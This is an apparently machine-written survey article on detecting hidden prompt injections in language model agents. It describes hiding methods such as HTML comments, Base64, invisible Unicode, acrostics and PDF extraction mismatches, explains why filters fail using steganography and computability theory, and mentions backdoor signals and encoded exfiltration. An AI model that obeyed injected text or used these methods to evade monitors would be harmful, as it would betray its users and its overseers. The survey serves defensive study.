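# Detecting obfuscated and encoded instructions aimed at language model agents

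## How an instruction can be hidden from people and filters and still reach a model

A language model agent is a language model that can take actions with tools, such as browsing the web, running code or sending email. It reads a lot of text that its user did not write, including web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and the output of other programs. Anyone who can write into those sources can leave a command there and hope that the agent carries it out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker does not enter the command through the agent's own interface. The command does not have to be visible to people. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed some 15,400 injected instructions on public web pages and servers, most of them not visible to human visitors.

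A hidden instruction is an injected command disguised so that a person, a filter or both fail to read it. A detector is anything that judges whether content contains such a command. It can be a list of fixed patterns, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or another language model. How well detectors can work depends first on what an agent takes in.

### One stream of text

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each a number. The agent's whole input is one sequence of these numbers. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that sets out a taxonomy of injections named PIAtlas, write the input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the developer's standing orders, u the user's message, and d the data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs. The model should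 follow s and u and treat d purely as material to work on. In an indirect injection the attacker places text in d that leads the model to treat it as an order. (The same text typed into u would be a direct injection.)

Nothing in the sequence enforces this division. The markers that show where the user's turn begins are also tokens, and outside content can imitate them, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out. The model converts every token into a vector by the same function, whoever wrote it, and the vector has no tag that records its origin, according to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026). A programmer can guarantee that a database engine never runs a stored value as a command, but language models offer no such guarantee, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection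 (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV asking for approval, a screening system that should only score the CV may approve it.

Developers train models to rank their sources by authority, and the vendors' documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give web pages, tool outputs and uploaded files no authority. But models learn this ranking in training and can fail to follow it.

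Whether a sentence is an injection also depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. This is an injection if the user asked the agent for a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user told the agent to do what the document says. A detector that sees only the document cannot distinguish the two cases.

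### Three ways of hiding one sentence

Suppose a user asks an agent when a café opens, and the agent fetches a web page that lists the café's hours. The page exists in three versions: the picture that a browser draws for a person, the text that a program extracts from the file, and the tokens that the model receives. If the café adds a harmless command, such as "Water the plants", in ordinary type, all three versions contain it.

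An instruction can be in a web page's source without being visible on the screen. Suppose someone puts a command in an HTML comment, a note in the source that browsers do not display, on a café's page. A visitor sees only the opening hours. If a program passes the full source to a model, the model receives the command in plain English, with the same tokens as if the café had printed it in large letters. If the program strips comments first, the command never reaches the model. Tiny type, text in the background colour and text beyond the edge of the screen hide commands from people in much the same way. A filter that reads the extracted text can still detect this hidden text, but a filter that looks only at a screenshot misses it.

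An author can hide a command such as "Water the plants" by changing its representation. In Base64, a standard way of writing any data with 64 common characters, it becomes `V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw==`. A person sees the string but cannot read it, and a filter that searches for "water" finds nothing. The text extracted from the page matches what the screen shows, but the model receives tokens for fragments of the string and has to work out the English. The author can also translate the command, for example into Finnish as "Kastele kasvit", though people who read Finnish will still understand it. Another method is to split the sentence between two paragraphs so that each half looks pointless alone. A filter can undo some of these changes by normalisation, which means converting different representations of a text to one standard form before inspecting it.

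Invisible characters combine the effects of display and representation, hiding an instruction both from people and from filters that search for ordinary letters. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, includes some with no visible shape, and an author can use them as an alphabet. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested two such alphabets, one of which needs eight invisible characters for each ordinary one. In that alphabet, "Water the plants" would be 128 characters long and take up no room on the screen.

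An instruction written in invisible characters is still in the model's input. *Out of Sight* (2026) explains that tokenisers turn these characters into token numbers like any others, and *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) checked this across several tokenisers. Only the tokeniser of the small model t5-small ignored any of the invisible characters, and it ignored six. About 22% of the invisible characters added exactly one token to the input, compared with 21% of emoji, so tokenisers handle the two similarly.

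**Steganography** hides a message inside innocent-looking content so that nobody suspects there is one. The café might print: "We open at nine. All rooms are heated. Tea is free. Every table has a lamp. Ring for service." The first letters of the sentences spell "water". The three versions of the text agree completely, and neither the person nor the filter detects the message, though both read every word. The model may well miss it too, since it has not been told to look at initials. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) includes acrostics of this sort in a benchmark of PDF files with hidden instructions.

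### Where the page and the extracted text part

The café page is a simple case because anyone can open its source. Office files and PDFs can separate the displayed page from its text more thoroughly. The PDF standard lets software draw a page and extract its text along separate paths, which helps with search and accessibility but was not designed to guarantee that the two results match. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) found 25 kinds of mismatch and tested seven commercial language model services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12, and the worst to 21. The software that prepared the file for the model mattered most. The same model could receive different text from the same PDF depending on whether the user used an API or a chat window.

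In some of these cases, every word on the page is visible, but the extractor returns different words. A filter that looks for hidden text therefore finds nothing.

A spreadsheet can show a person one value and give a model another. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget whose total appears on screen as $1,000, because the cell's format displays figures in thousands, while a common extractor returns the stored value of 1,000,000. Across ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, Li counted 31 places where text can sit and where at least one extractor's output differs from what a person sees. Nineteen expose text that the person cannot see, and the other 12 omit text that the person can see. Li's attacks mislead a model about a document's content and contain no commands, so they are not prompt injections, but a place that exposes unseen text could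 hold a command as easily as a false figure.

The order of the steps also affects detection. Many systems flatten a PDF to plain text before running their filter. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that flattening discards positions, fonts and rendering settings, and with them the evidence that a line was never visible. For example, if an invoice contains "Water the plants" in white type on a white background, a filter that runs before flattening can flag the hidden text, but one that runs afterward has only the words, which look harmless.

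Web agents do not all read the same version of a page. Some read the HTML source, while others read Markdown (plain text with light formatting), a screenshot, or the accessibility tree (an outline that browsers build for screen readers). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BrowseSafe++* that converting a page between versions can remove or alter an injection, so they kept only pages where the injection survived in all four. The version still affected detection. When used as a detector, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 46% of innocent pages when reading HTML, 33% when reading Markdown and 26% when reading accessibility trees.

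### What counts as obfuscation

Obfuscation usually means changing a text's form while keeping its meaning, and encoding is one kind of it. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis define it more exactly as a change in how legible the text is to inspection. The attacker exploits the gap between what a defence checks and what the model can read. This definition covers altered characters, encodings, other languages, fragments, noise around the instruction and plain rewording. Obfuscation accounts for 5% of the attack templates they labelled from benchmarks and 69% of those from a contest with live attackers.

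PIAtlas counts text hidden only on screen, such as an HTML comment, as delivery (how the instruction reaches the model) and not as obfuscation, because the words in the model's input are unchanged. Text that uses invisible Unicode characters counts as obfuscation because it reaches the input in altered form.

Chang and colleagues instead classify an instruction by whether it appears in the view a reviewer inspects and, separately, by whether the reviewer can understand it once exposed without decoding, translating or reassembling it. The HTML comment is hidden but directly interpretable, while a Base64 string on the page is visible but requires a transformation. They classified a documented case with invisible Unicode characters as "hidden" and "directly interpretable" because the text is plain once someone reveals it. PIAtlas would file that case under obfuscation. The two schemes do not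 contradict each other, but a count of "obfuscated attacks" under one cannot be used to estimate a count of "transformed instructions" under the other.

Chang and colleagues also warn against assuming that an encoded instruction will get through. A filter that cannot read a string can still reject it for looking odd. Few café pages have a reason to include Base64, and a run of 128 invisible characters is even more unusual. An instruction in plain, polite English may be harder to catch because it resembles the legitimate requests around it. A filter that strips all invisible characters will also damage innocent text, because some Indian scripts and many emoji need certain ones, as Graves notes.

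### Measuring a detector

Three rates recur in this field. The detection rate is the share of hostile items that a detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, and its meaning depends on what a study takes the aim to be. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 emails before an agent reads them, 100 of which hold a hidden instruction to water the plants (the counts are invented):

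| | Flagged and blocked | Passed, agent ignores it | Passed, agent obeys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with the instruction | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent emails | 45 | 855 | none to obey | 900 |

The detection rate is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The attack success rate is 5% if success means the agent waters the plants, and 20% if success means getting past the detector.

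Benchmarks differ in what they count as a successful attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the detector passes it, and deliberately does not measure what the model does next. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for CV screening, counts an attack as successful when the model obeys the injected directive, scores the candidate higher by more than a set margin, or moves the candidate to the most favourable class. It compares each CV with the same CV without the injection, so that a good candidate's own merits are not mistaken for an effect of the attack. Success rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

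A detection rate alone is just as easy to misread. A detector that flags everything in Base64 will catch every Base64 attack. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unread or Unenforced?* that such a score is meaningless without the same detector's false alarm rate on innocent content in the same encoding. They studied two classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests in general. Even before any encoding, the classifiers' false alarm rates on the same innocent prompts differed by 22 percentage points.

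### Evading the detector and being obeyed

In the invented table, 20 instructions pass and the agent obeys five. Real tests also show that models obey only some of the hidden instructions that reach them. Graves hid a request to reply with a particular word in invisible characters and gave it to five models, the newest of them GPT-5.2. Without tools or any hint that a message was there, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code and an explanation of the encoding, the most susceptible complied in nearly every trial. So the models could decode the message but seldom did so unprompted. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covered 14,560 runs of the agent software DeepSeek Harness and recorded full success for the attacker in 5.6% and an explicit refusal in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the hostile content reached the model but the attack failed.

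Wording that helps an instruction evade a detector can also make a model less likely to obey it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants wrote emails to make a simulated assistant send a message without permission. The organisers recorded what the assistant did even when a detector had caught the email. In the first phase, about 180,000 emails went undetected, and the assistant called its sending tool for 7,200 of them, or 4%. Detectors caught about 183,000, and for those it called the tool 34,000 times, or 19%. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off in which wording that evades a detector tends to be weaker as a command. The comparison is loose because it pools emails written against different detectors and models.

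The trade-off is not universal. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a set of injections on two models with no other protection. Attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded about as often (39% to 44% of the time) as those the detectors flagged (37% to 46%), possibly because the contest's participants knew which defences they faced and adapted their wording. More than half of the injections failed even without a detector, so an attack that a detector misses will not necessarily succeed.

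Chen and colleagues found that some models flag an injection when asked to look for one but follow the same injection while carrying out a task. Conversely, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports that a blatant injection can produce a strong signal inside a model yet be easy for that model to reject. A detector built on such signals may work best on attacks that the model can already reject easily.

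When a classifier misses an encoded instruction, Zhang and colleagues ask whether it failed to recover the meaning or recovered it and still returned "safe". More training on verdicts might fix the second problem but will not fix the first, because the classifier has no meaning to act on. An attack success rate does not distinguish between the two.

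## What covert channel theory says about detecting hidden messages

A detector that cannot decode a string may still detect that a page contains something unusual. Computer security researchers have long studied this problem in their work on covert channels, which are paths that carry information although a system's designers did not intend them for communication. Some of the limits they proved hold for every possible detector. But their work concerned programs, images and network traffic, and not all of their results apply to text that a language model processes.

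### The program that leaks through its bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs another firm's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

The program could write the data to a file that its owner can open. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, while a second program measures the machine's speed and reads fast and slow periods as ones and zeros. A suitable code will get the message through even if the effect is faint, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for paths like the second, which nobody intended to carry information at all. The owner must also receive a bill, which Lampson called a legitimate channel, and the program can encode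 data in the amounts.

A hidden instruction on a web page has more in common with the bill than with the machine's speed. The user wants the agent to read the page, so nobody can close the path, and the trouble lies in what else arrives over it. (The direction differs. Lampson's data leaks out, while an injected instruction comes in.)

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so the remedies in his note do not depend on catching a leak in progress. In one, the customer determines what goes into each channel, for example by calculating the bill from published prices. An easier remedy is to allow some leakage but limit the amount, for example by requiring a strict format for bills that leaves room for only a few bits or tens of bits of hidden data.

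The same remedy would work on a café's web page. Suppose a simple program extracts the opening and closing times, to the minute, and passes only those to the agent. Two times of day can carry about 21 bits, and "Water the plants" takes 128 bits in ordinary characters, so the instruction does not fit, even if no one has detected it. The agent would also miss useful information, such as a notice that the café closes on Mondays.

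### Two prisoners and a warden

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described the problem of hidden messages in the form researchers still use. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, and a warden reads every letter between them. The warden forwards letters that look innocent and punishes the pair at any sign of secret writing, so they have to hide the existence of any secret message. The story stood for a classified question about arms control. As Anderson and Petitcolas recount in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998), the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report how many missiles a site held, but it must not reveal where they were.

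Even if the host country had decrypted every transmission, it could still have missed a hidden message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a cipher in which each message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text under the host's key. The sender transmits a secret bit by choosing between the two forms, so the host can read every message without finding anything wrong.

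Ordinary text offers similar choices. In Unicode, the last letter of "café" can be written as one character or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent character. The word looks the same either way, so a writer could use the choice to signal a one or a zero. A program that converts every "é" to the first form erases any such signal without having to detect it.

That program is an active warden. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish passive wardens, who monitor traffic and raise an alarm, from active wardens, who try to remove every possible hidden message from it. The distinction is still used for computer networks, where *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) counts statistical analysis of traffic among the passive techniques. If emails are normalised and then scored by a classifier for injected instructions, the normalisation step is an active warden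 and the classifier is a passive one.

### A limit on every passive warden

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's job as a statistical test. Innocent content follows a probability distribution P_C, and content with a hidden message follows another, P_S. The warden sees one item and has to decide which distribution produced it. If the two distributions are identical, the warden can do no better than guess.

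Cachin measures the difference between them by relative entropy:

D(P_C || P_S) = Σ P_C(c) · log₂( P_C(c) / P_S(c) )

The sum runs over every possible item c. For each one, the logarithm measures how much more likely c is among innocent content than among content with a hidden message. The formula averages this over innocent content. The result is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

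Suppose a café's innocent notices open with one of four greetings, each used a quarter of the time. Notices with a hidden message open with one of eight greetings, the original four plus four new ones, each used an eighth of the time. Each of the original four is then twice as likely in an innocent notice as in one with a hidden message. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so D is 1.

The limit on detectors follows from one more fact: no processing of the items can increase the relative entropy between the two distributions. A detector is a form of processing, since it turns each item into a verdict of "flag" or "pass". Let α be its false alarm rate and β its miss rate, the share of hidden messages that it passes. If D is at most ε, then the relative entropy between the verdicts is at most ε too:

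α · log₂( α / (1 − β) ) + (1 − α) · log₂( (1 − α) / β ) ≤ ε

For a warden who never accuses the innocent, α is zero. The first term vanishes and the second becomes log₂(1/β), which gives β ≥ 2^(−ε). With ε = 0.1, the warden misses at least 93.3% of hidden messages. With ε = 5, the floor is one in 32, or 3.1%. Solving the inequality for a warden who tolerates some false alarms gives somewhat higher ceilings on detection:

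| ε | Highest possible detection rate, no false alarms | Highest possible detection rate, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 98% |

These are upper limits, and a real detector may fall well short of them. In the greeting example, a warden can reach the limit by flagging the four new greetings, which catches exactly half of the hidden messages and no innocent notices. Suppose instead that there are only two greetings. Innocent notices use them equally often, while notices with a hidden message use them in a ratio of three to one. The formula allows a detection rate of up to 13% without false alarms, but the actual rate is zero, because both greetings occur in innocent notices and flagging either would cause false alarms.

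Repetition helps the warden because relative entropies add up when a sender hides something in each of several independent messages. Fifty messages with ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 5, which lowers the minimum miss rate from 93% for one message to 3% for all fifty. A detector does not get this advantage against an attacker who needs only one email to reach one agent. It might get it against an attacker who sends the same disguise to thousands of inboxes, if someone analyzes those emails together.

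The rule about processing also explains why it matters whether software filters a PDF before or after flattening it to plain text. Flattening cannot raise the relative entropy and may lower it, so the best possible detector for the full file is at least as good as the best one for the flattened text. But a weak filter that recognizes only English words may well do better on decoded text.

Cachin warns that the theorem's usefulness depends on how well P_C describes real content. A properly encrypted message looks like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden wherever innocent content is also random bits. But no warden would let prisoners exchange pages of random bits, and a Base64 string on a café's page can stand out in the same way. If innocent pages never contained Base64, the two distributions would not overlap, D would be infinite and the bound would put no limit on detection. In practice,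 some innocent pages do contain it, and nobody has an exact P_C for web pages or email. The theorem therefore cannot supply a detection rate for any real filter, but it explains why a disguise is harder to detect the more closely it resembles ordinary writing.

### The square root law

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) sets out the square root law, which applies to hiding methods that leave any statistical trace. At a fixed risk of detection, the amount a sender can hide grows with the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent content that holds the message. A cover 100 times longer can carry only about 10 times as much hidden content.

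To see why, suppose the cover is a record of 10,000 coin flips, and the sender hides data in a way that adds some heads. The number of heads in an untouched record typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so 50 extra heads are hard to notice. With 1,000,000 flips, the typical difference from the expected count is about 500, so the sender can add 500 heads at the same risk. Adding 5,000, the same proportion as before, would shift the count by ten times its typical variation, and a warden who only counts heads would catch it almost every time.

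Ker's theorem gives a precise threshold for detecting a message of size m hidden in a cover of n symbols. As n grows, some detector's error rate approaches zero if m grows faster than √n, but no detector does much better than guessing if m grows more slowly.

The law assumes that the sender cannot imitate innocent content perfectly and that the warden knows the statistics of innocent content. A sender who could imitate it perfectly could hide an amount proportional to the length of the cover and never be caught. The simplest version also assumes that the symbols of the cover are independent of one another. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the proof to covers in which each symbol depends on the one before it, provided that the sender's changes are independent of each other. In human writing, symbols also depend on others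 much further back.

The square root law does not always hold, even for photographs. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) discusses earlier experiments in which a sender spread data over as many as 16,000 images and used a detector to choose where to put it. The amount the sender could safely hide grew as the number of images to the power 0.85, so 100 times as many images could carry about 50 times as much data. The proposed explanation was that detectors barely respond to changes in some images, so the sender could hide the most data in those. Dworetzky and Fridrich found that the sender's advantage generally shrank when the warden used a different detector from the sender's, regardless of which detector was better.

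A longer document helps an attacker hide an instruction of fixed length only if the attacker scatters slight changes across the whole file, and then the reader would need to know where to look for them. This is because the law describes small changes to features that vary in innocent content anyway, as the count of heads does. "Water the plants" takes 128 bits, and a run of 128 invisible characters in an English document that would otherwise have none is as conspicuous in a book as on a single page.

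### Wardens who alter everything

An active warden can alter a letter without deciding whether it contains a hidden message. Anderson and Petitcolas describe twentieth-century postal censors who deleted X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram about someone's father, and the recipient wired back to ask whether he was dead or deceased.

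Software can do the same to a recording. Anderson and Petitcolas deleted some sound samples and duplicated others, and found that they could alter one in 500 in classical music before they or their colleagues heard any difference. This jitter was enough to confuse a typical scheme for hiding copyright marks in audio. They also state that an active warden can block hidden messages completely if the warden understands the communication as well as its users do and the innocent information separates cleanly from the parts that could have been different. The warden can then replace those parts with noise.

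Network traffic nearly meets the second condition, because published standards define what most parts of a data packet mean. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* describes a warden built into a firewall and introduces minimal requisite fidelity, a measure of how accurately data must be preserved to remain acceptable to users while destroying anything hidden in it. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a design in which all traffic, suspicious or not, passes through such wardens.

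In text, rewording destroys an acrostic. If a program changes the café's "We open at nine. All rooms are heated" to "The café opens at nine. Every room has heating", it removes the hidden "water" and the visitor still gets the same information. The same program would ruin a poem, a quotation, a line of code or a contract in which the exact wording matters. Milder treatment, such as stripping out invisible characters, also has drawbacks.

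Rewording does not stop an instruction written in plain language. If "Water the plants" becomes "Give the plants some water", an agent can still obey it. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a hiding method that also survives rewording, in which a writer encodes a message as the places in a short story and the order in which they appear. A censor could remove the message only by reworking the plot. To remove a plainly worded command, a warden must first detect it by recognising that it is a command.

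Hidden messages are also fragile when sender and receiver share no key. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a message grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length, so the warden needs to damage a smaller share of a longer cover. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state* (Craver, Li and Yu) explains that without a key, the warden knows the code and can target its most vulnerable bits. The sender cannot add recognisable markers or error correction, because these would reveal the message.

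This result carries over poorly to injected instructions. It concerns messages that must look exactly like random bits, whereas language is redundant, so a model that reads "Watxr the plants" will probably understand it. Even in Base64, one wrong character spoils only a letter or two of the decoded English. A few random errors would therefore not reliably stop an injected instruction.

### What changes without a shared key

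Anderson and Petitcolas assume that the opponent knows the method and that security must depend on the key alone, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Alice and Bob agreed on a key before their arrest. Bob uses it to find which letters or pixels to read, and the warden knows everything except the key.

An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page usually has no prior agreement with the agent, and the agent is not looking for a message. The model has to decode the instruction using general knowledge, such as the Base64 or Finnish it learned in training, or clues in the text, such as a note that explains the encoding. A detector can have the same knowledge and read the same note. If the detector is a copy of the agent's model and receives the same input, it can in principle decode whatever the agent can.

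Graves's experiment with invisible characters fits this argument, since models complied often only when they had both a code tool and an explanation of the encoding. An attacker would have to put that explanation where the agent reads it, and a detector might read it there too.

Anderson and Petitcolas showed that Alice can write to Bob secretly without a prior agreement if Bob has published an encryption key. She encrypts the message with the public key and hides the result in small changes to an innocent file. Anyone can extract the hidden bits, which look random, but only Bob has the private key that decrypts them. *Public Key Steganography* gives such protocols and proves them secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. These protocols still depend on Bob having a key that the warden lacks and trying it on every file that arrives. An unwitting agent has no such key and does not check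 incoming files for hidden messages.

The attacker resembles Simmons's warden more than the prisoners in one respect, because the warden hoped to slip a forged letter into their exchange. The prisoners would therefore write to each other only if they could authenticate what they received. Elizabeth I's secret police did this in 1586, when they added a forged postscript to a letter from Mary, Queen of Scots, and obtained the names of her fellow conspirators. An agent that reads its user's orders and a stranger's web page in one stream of tokens has no comparable way to check who wrote each sentence.

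The argument from the missing key fails when the detector is less capable than the model. A small classifier may be unable to interpret Finnish or decode Base64, and then the model's greater skill works like a key the detector lacks. Theorists have proved limits of this kind for filters with less computing power than the model they protect. Limited time can have the same effect. An agent may spend several minutes on a puzzle with a code tool, while a detector may have a fraction of a second per page and many possible encodings to try.

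It also fails when the agent has information that the detector lacks. If an attacker splits an instruction between two pages and the detector checks each page separately, each half may look harmless, but the agent sees the whole instruction. A document that only the agent can open may also serve as a key. Anderson and Petitcolas describe the book cipher, in which a message consists of pointers to words in a book that both parties own. Similarly, a web page might tell an agent to carry out the third item on the office notice board, which is "Water the plants". The detector can see the pointer and may flag it as odd, but it cannot see the item itself. An attacker with influence over the model's training could also train the model to recognize a secret signal, which would fully restore the prisoners' shared key.

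Giving the detector everything the agent sees would close some of these gaps. Cachin's model allows for outside information that everyone knows, such as the local weather in the prisoners' case, and this can help a warden judge what is normal. For an agent, the most useful information of this kind is the user's request. A warden can treat any escape plan as forbidden, but the same line in a document can be an attack or part of the task, depending on what the user asked for.

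A polite request in plain English has nothing to decode, so the missing key doesn't help the detector catch it. Detection then depends on how much such requests differ from ordinary correspondence. If the relative entropy between the two is 0.1, a detector that never flags an innocent email will catch at most 7% of the attacks, however much computing power it has.

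## What computing theory says about the limits of filters

Cachin's bound applies to every detector, however powerful. Real detectors have further limits because they are programs that have to finish, usually quickly. Some questions have no program that answers them correctly in every case, and others appear to have only slow programs. Proofs of this kind concern the hardest cases, so they rule out perfect filters but don't show how often a filter will fail.

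### Cohen's contradiction

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Could a checker examine any program at all and say correctly whether it is a virus? Cohen's argument that it could not appeared as early as 1984, in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, and takes only a few steps:

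1. Suppose that a perfect checker, D, exists. Given any program, D finishes and returns either "virus" or "not a virus", and it is always right.
2. Someone could then write a program, C, that runs D on C's own code. If D returns "virus", C does nothing. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program.
3. If D returns "virus" for C, then C infects nothing, so D is wrong.
4. If D returns "not a virus", then C infects something, so D is wrong again.

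D is therefore imperfect, and the same argument applies to any other checker. Watching programs run instead of reading their code does not help. Cohen points out that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets the definition of a virus, although its behaviour is legitimate. To tell legitimate from illegitimate behaviour, a checker would have to judge the compiler's input, which leads back to the original problem.

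But C defeats only D. Another checker may classify C correctly, and D's makers could add C to a list of exceptions, although the revised D would then have a new C of its own. Cohen writes that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that gets around it. He suggests accepting a checker that flags some harmless programs and misses some viruses but catches many. A checker can also avoid misses by returning "virus" whenever it can't establish that a program is harmless. It is still wrong about C, but the mistake only blocks a program that would have done nothing.

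### From programs to agents

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the same argument to agents. For any program that labels agents safe or unsafe, they construct an agent that runs the program on itself and does the opposite of what the program predicts. They also prove that no filter between an agent and its tools can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while letting all others through. A list of approved tools does not solve this if one of them can run arbitrary code.

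A filter for web pages judges text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers filters on text that a model produces. It shows that if the model can produce every finite string, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine for every string whether it breaks the policy. A ban on certain phrases, for example, is decidable. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

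Whether a text would lead its reader to do harm can be undecidable, but the proof assumes a reader that carries out any program written into the text exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues state that an agent reading documents does not meet this description merely because it is open to prompt injection. The models in Graves's experiment, for example, mostly ignored the hidden request.

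If texts have a maximum length, a finite table of correct verdicts exists, although for an undecidable policy no general method can produce the table for every length. Franco and Gershenson find that if a program can recognise dangerous requests, it can also determine whether an agent with bounded memory and running time will ever make one. But this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and probably no method solves it quickly in every case. A tester who can only observe an agent's responses may have to try every state it can reach, which can mean 10,000,000,009 states if its memory holds ten digits.

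### Codes that only the reader knows

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use encoding directly in their theorem in *LLM Censorship*. In their setup, a user wants forbidden content from a model whose output passes through a filter that classifies text by its meaning. A reversible code preserves meaning for anyone who can undo it, so an encrypted copy of a forbidden text is just as forbidden if the recipient has the key.

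Suppose a filter forbids "Water the plants" and permits "We open at nine". If the model and the reader have a code that swaps the two sentences, "We open at nine" delivers the forbidden instruction. The sentence alone does not reveal whether they are using such a code. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible code swaps them, so a filter that has to guard against every code cannot permit some texts and forbid others. In the theorem's terms, the set P of permitted strings up to some length is either empty or contains every such string.

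This conclusion rests on two assumptions. The model must be able to apply any code the user describes, which is more plausible when it has a tool for running programs. The filter must also allow for a reader who might know any code. The second assumption fits a human user who chose the code, but not an agent reading a stranger's web page, since the agent and the stranger usually share no key.

Glukhov and colleagues state that the theorem covers a model's outputs, not its inputs. For inputs they rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. That argument has the same limits as Cohen's. The theorem about codes is more relevant after an injection has succeeded, when an agent might send private data to an attacker in a code the attacker chose.

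Even a filter that permits only two different replies can leak information if the user can ask repeatedly. One reply stands for zero and the other for one, so spelling out "Water the plants" at eight bits per character would take 128 replies. Glukhov and colleagues present this as a worst case that assumes few restrictions on what the user may ask.

### A fast filter in front of a slow model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, replace the question of what a filter can decide with the question of what it can decide in the time available. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before a model does. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of hostile prompts with three properties:

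- The hostile prompts make the model produce harmful output.
- On innocent prompts, the model almost always behaves like an ordinary one.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the hostile prompts from the innocent ones noticeably better than by guessing.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. A time-lock puzzle locks a message quickly, but opening it takes a long series of steps that extra processors cannot shorten. The formal theorem uses a design that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Cryptographers believe that this design is secure but have not proved it. If it is secure, the model has enough time to open the message but the filter does not.

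The theorem applies only to filters that run for far less time than the model. If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, for example, and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters limited to far fewer than a thousand steps. This illustration is rough, because the theorem describes growth rates and not particular sizes, but it clearly does not cover a filter that takes half as long as the model.

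Two further theorems remove the need for a speed gap by letting the model cooperate with the attacker:

| What the model and attacker have | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Time-lock puzzles are secure | Those much faster than the model |
| A shared secret key | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, hard to reverse | All that run in polynomial time |
| A public key, with the private key known only to the model | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |

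Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. The last two rows assume a key that an ordinary agent and a stranger's web page don't have. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters on a model's output. It applies even to filters that run longer than the model, but only where the harm in an output is hard to recognise.

These theorems prove only that some such model exists, not that every model, or any current one, behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and solves them, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a reason not to promise that an external filter will protect every possible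 model, but it is weak evidence about current agents.

### A filter as capable as the model

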